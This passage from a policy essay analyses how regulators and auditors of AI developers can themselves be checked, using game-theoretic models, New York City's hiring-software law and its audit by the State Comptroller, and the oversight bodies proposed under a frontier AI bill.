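Heavy penalties for officials are a limited substitute for re-checks, because an official has only so much to lose and a developer may have far more at stake. If the official's silence saves the developer 1,000 instead of 100, the favour can be worth 600 to the official, and a penalty of 140 deters the official only if the outsider re-checks 81 percent of cases. Larger fines on developers also make more re-checks necessary, because they increase what a developer gains by hiding a violation. A legislature that raises those fines should therefore pay for more re-checks.

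The arrangement fails if the developer can also bribe the outsider. Both the developer and the official have a reason to bribe an outsider who finds the violation. If the outsider earns nothing extra for reporting, a small favour may be enough. Suppose half of all outsiders would accept one. Re-checking 30 percent of cases would then expose only 15 percent, so the government would have to re-check 60 percent to expose 30 percent. If more than 70 percent of outsiders would accept a favour, even re-checking every case would not expose enough. A heavier penalty makes this problem worse because the official will pay more to avoid it.

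An outsider who checks an official should depend on different people than the official does, but need not be a better person. A developer that has spent years building friendly ties with an office in the Commerce Department may have little to offer an auditor who works for Congress. Adding more outsiders also helps, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism.

These models are about officials who know of a violation and hide it. An overworked official who never noticed the violation can't be paid to hide it, and a penalty won't give that official more time or skill.

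### Users who look at the regulator's record

Users can also put pressure on a regulator with a bad record by refusing to adopt AI systems. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this as an evolutionary game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Regulators get their funding only when users adopt AI.

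In one set of simulations, adoption adds 4 to the regulator's payoff, enforcement subtracts 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer subtracts another 0.5. This gives the regulator the following payoffs.

| Developer | Regulator enforces | Regulator doesn't, and users adopt anyway | Regulator doesn't, and users check its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 4 | 0 |

If users adopt AI regardless, the regulator always earns more by doing nothing. Developers then stop paying for safety, and users stop adopting AI if unsafe AI does them more harm than good. Heavier fines on developers make no difference because the regulator doesn't impose them.

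Rewarding the regulator for each unsafe developer it catches helps only partly. With a reward of 2, a regulator that enforces gets a payoff of 5 when the developer is unsafe, but still only 3.5 when the developer is safe. Once most developers are safe, regulators have few violators to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return. This cycle repeats indefinitely in some simulations.

Users who check the regulator's record can break the cycle, because a regulator with a bad record loses its funding even when every developer is safe. On these numbers, the regulator gains from enforcing as long as more than one user in eight checks. But this conditional trust was no longer enough when Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, which is more than the regulator earns from adoption. They think high costs are plausible for frontier AI.

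The model fits a private verifier better than a government agency. A verifier that nobody trusts may lose its clients, but Congress doesn't set an agency's budget by how many people use chatbots. An AI system can also harm people who never use it, and they can't respond by giving it up.

Users also have to learn the record from someone. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators, who can pay to investigate or simply guess. Investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance of guessing wrong times everything at stake in being right. If a correct recommendation earns a commentator 10, a wrong one costs 5, and guesses are wrong 20 percent of the time, an investigation is worth at most

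0.2 × (10 + 5) = 3.

A newspaper may neglect a regulator that usually does its job, since it is fairly safe to guess that all is well. Whom the commentators investigate also matters. If they expose unsafe developers, users avoid those developers, but the regulator gains nothing by enforcing. The regulator has to enforce to keep its funding when commentators expose lax regulators instead.

In another experiment, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o, and then copies of Mistral Large, play the three roles in the game. The models generally trusted and cooperated less than the theory predicted, and conditional trust sometimes made matters worse. The results depended on which model was playing, so they are weak evidence about how real officials would behave.

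### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and implemented in July 2023, let outsiders compare a regulator's record with the facts. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains what the law requires. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Each violation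 can cost up to $1,500 a day.

This audit is much easier than any proposed for frontier AI, because the auditor mostly needs a table of results and some arithmetic. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

It is hard to decide who has to comply. The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that this leaves companies to decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A recruiter who looks at the software's score before considering everything else could sincerely decide either way.

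*Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Those without a posted audit may have broken the law, used no automated hiring software, or decided that their software fell outside the law's definition. An outsider can't tell which, hence the study's title. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have been more likely to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

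### The State Comptroller's audit of the city agency

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, published an audit that described the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 as "ineffective".

The agency relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general telephone line, with concerns about hiring software. Seventy-five percent of their calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Few people complained, and the agency hadn't looked into why. This may be partly because applicants can't easily tell that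 software rejected them if the employer posts no notice.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the agency's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The agency had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The sample probably left out the worst offenders, since it included only companies that had published an audit.

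If all 17 violations were real, the agency noticed at most 6 percent of them. In the earlier example of vigilant incentives, the government had to notice more than 20 percent of auditors' failures before thorough auditing became profitable. The comparison is rough because some of the 17 may have been the employers' mistakes, not the auditors'. Still, an auditor who did careless work in New York faced little risk of being caught by the city.

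The agency had written an enforcement workbook but not used it, and had rarely consulted the city's own technology office. This looks more like neglect than collusion with employers, although a captured agency could produce the same record. Repeating the agency's work was useful because it revealed the poor enforcement without anyone having to prove a motive.

The agency replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Because it didn't look for violations itself, it had little basis for saying that they weren't widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more help from the technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them,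 or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The Comptroller could publish the findings but couldn't make the agency act on them. The same office had audited the city's own use of AI in 2023, and by August 2026 the city had carried out only some of the audit's recommendations, according to City & State (2026).

Enforcement may now improve, mainly because the city has a new mayor. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The Comptroller's audit probably gave him a useful list of problems to fix, but a mayor who didn't care about the law could have ignored it.

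### Who can examine whom in frontier AI

Several existing or proposed bodies could do what the Comptroller did, but some of them can examine only auditors. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, under which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security is the main regulator.

| Body | Can it examine the regulator? | Can it examine the auditors? | What can it do about a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
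| Under Secretary | No, it is the regulator | Yes | Revoke a verifier's licence |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Yes, under its general powers | Yes, in a yearly report | Tell Congress |
| Commerce Department's inspector general | Yes | Only where they deal with the department | Publish findings, refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Federal courts | Yes, mostly after it has acted | Rarely, because of the IVOs' immunity | Overturn a decision |
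| State attorneys general | No, but they can act when it doesn't | Only by reading their reports | Sue developers |
| Audit standards board | No | No, it only writes their rules | Change the rules |
| Inspection board for auditors | No | Yes | Fine or ban an auditor |

The bill disciplines IVOs mainly by revoking their licences. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on finding, for example, that an IVO had lost its independence, that its methods were obsolete, or that the catastrophic risks of models it had verified were not acceptably controlled. In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying it out. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, praises the power to remove a verifier whose work proves unreliable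 in practice.

The exception gives IVOs a good reason to report bad news. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, so that they can show they flagged whichever one later causes trouble. A developer with 200 recommendations may find it hard to tell which five matter.

The larger problem is that the Under Secretary has to make the finding. Revoking a licence would mean admitting that an IVO the Under Secretary had approved was not good enough. In a market with only two or three IVOs, revocation could also leave several developers without one. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences but does not require them to publish their advice. The Under Secretary would find a public recommendation to revoke a licence much harder to ignore than a private one.

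### What Congress would learn about the regulator

The GAO's yearly report under the July bill would cover the IVOs' independence, the number of IVOs, and whether they could meet demand. The bill doesn't require the GAO to report on whether the Under Secretary was licensing weak IVOs or ignoring their findings. The first report would come within a year of the law's enactment, before any developer had to hire an IVO, so the GAO might have no finished assessments to review.

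The Under Secretary's reports would leave out some of the most useful facts. The bill would let the public report serious safety incidents but would require the Under Secretary to review only developers' reports. The yearly report to Congress would cover the incidents the Under Secretary had reviewed, so if 300 people reported a problem and nobody read their messages, Congress would not find out from this report. New York City's misdirected telephone calls suggest this could easily happen.

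Congress would also receive every emergency order against a model and a twice-yearly report on the Commerce Department's use of that power, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Those documents would help Congress notice a Secretary who used the power too aggressively. But if a Secretary failed to act on an IVO's warning about an imminent catastrophe, there would be no order to send to Congress.

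Congress could fix much of this by having the GAO repeat a sample of the Under Secretary's work, as the Comptroller did in New York. IVOs must report at least every six months, so five very large developers would generate at least ten reports a year. The GAO could draw three at random, matching the 30 percent in the earlier illustration, and examine how the Under Secretary handled each one. If the stakes were ten times higher, the GAO would need to examine nine of the ten, which would still be manageable. Congress should also add the GAO to the July bill's short list of officials who may see unredacted assessments.

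The Commerce Department's inspector general could do similar work without any new law. Inspectors general audit and investigate their own departments and can demand internal documents. They know their departments better than the GAO does, but their jobs are less secure. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, whereas only Congress can remove the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term.

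### Courts and state attorneys general

Courts are better at restraining a strict regulator than at getting a lenient one to act. Under the July bill, a developer could challenge an emergency order at a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in federal court in Washington. The bill has no equivalent procedure for someone who thinks the Secretary should have issued an order.

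General American law is a weak check on a regulator that fails to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs states used for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should usually not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A court is more likely to step in when a statute sets a firm duty, such as the bill's 180-day deadline for licensing rules. Even then, whoever sues has to show that the delay harmed them, which is hard when the harm is a slightly higher risk of catastrophe.

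State attorneys general could act even if the federal regulator did not. Any of them could sign up to receive incident reports, including reports from the public that the Under Secretary never reviewed. They could also receive IVOs' assessments, though perhaps only in redacted form. An IVO could refer a developer's violation directly to the US attorney general and the participating states, and a state could then sue the developer.

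But the federal government could take over. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could start a case over the same violations while that suit continued. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put its case on hold. These rules would spare a developer from fighting the same case in several courts at once, but they would also let a captured administration file a weak suit, settle it for a small sum and possibly end the matter for everyone. A requirement that a judge approve such settlements after hearing from the states would reduce that danger.

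### Boards that write standards and boards that inspect auditors

An audit standards board sets rules for how auditors work. For company accounts, it might specify how an auditor should confirm that a customer owes the money the company has recorded. AI has nothing as mature, though the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a start. Inspectors still have to re-check auditors' work, but standards make those re-checks more useful because inspectors can compare the work with a rule instead of a personal opinion.

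Before 2002, American accountants handled much of their own oversight. Their professional association set the auditing standards, and large firms reviewed each other's work. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. A firm that reviews a rival this year may be reviewed by that rival later, so each has a reason to be lenient.

For auditors of public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee to fund it, so an audit firm can't punish the board by taking its business elsewhere. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that 46 percent of the audits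 it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. It often picks audits that look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

KPMG hired some of the board's own staff, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a board employee who was hoping for a job at the firm. KPMG could then tidy up those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board. Inspecting 30 percent of a firm's audits doesn't deter poor work on the rest if the firm knows in advance which ones will be inspected.

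A similar board for AI could inspect the compliance auditors and IVOs of all the frontier developers, which would reduce the danger that one Under Secretary protects a favourite IVO. With only about five developers, the board couldn't keep secret whose audits it would inspect, but it could keep secret which parts it would repeat, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat visited without warning. However, developers and auditors could try to influence the board too, and it would examine only auditors. In accounting, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the equivalent board, and the GAO and Congress can oversee the Commission.

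Congress can also abolish the board. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the accounting board and moved its work to the Commission, but the Senate dropped that provision.

Illinois will be the first to need someone to do this work, because its audits begin in 2028 whatever Congress decides. The state already has an auditor general, whom the legislature appoints for ten years to audit state agencies. That office could check whether the attorney general and the emergency management agency had read the developers' audit reports and acted on them. But both receive only redacted reports, so the auditor general probably couldn't tell whether the developers had removed the worst findings.
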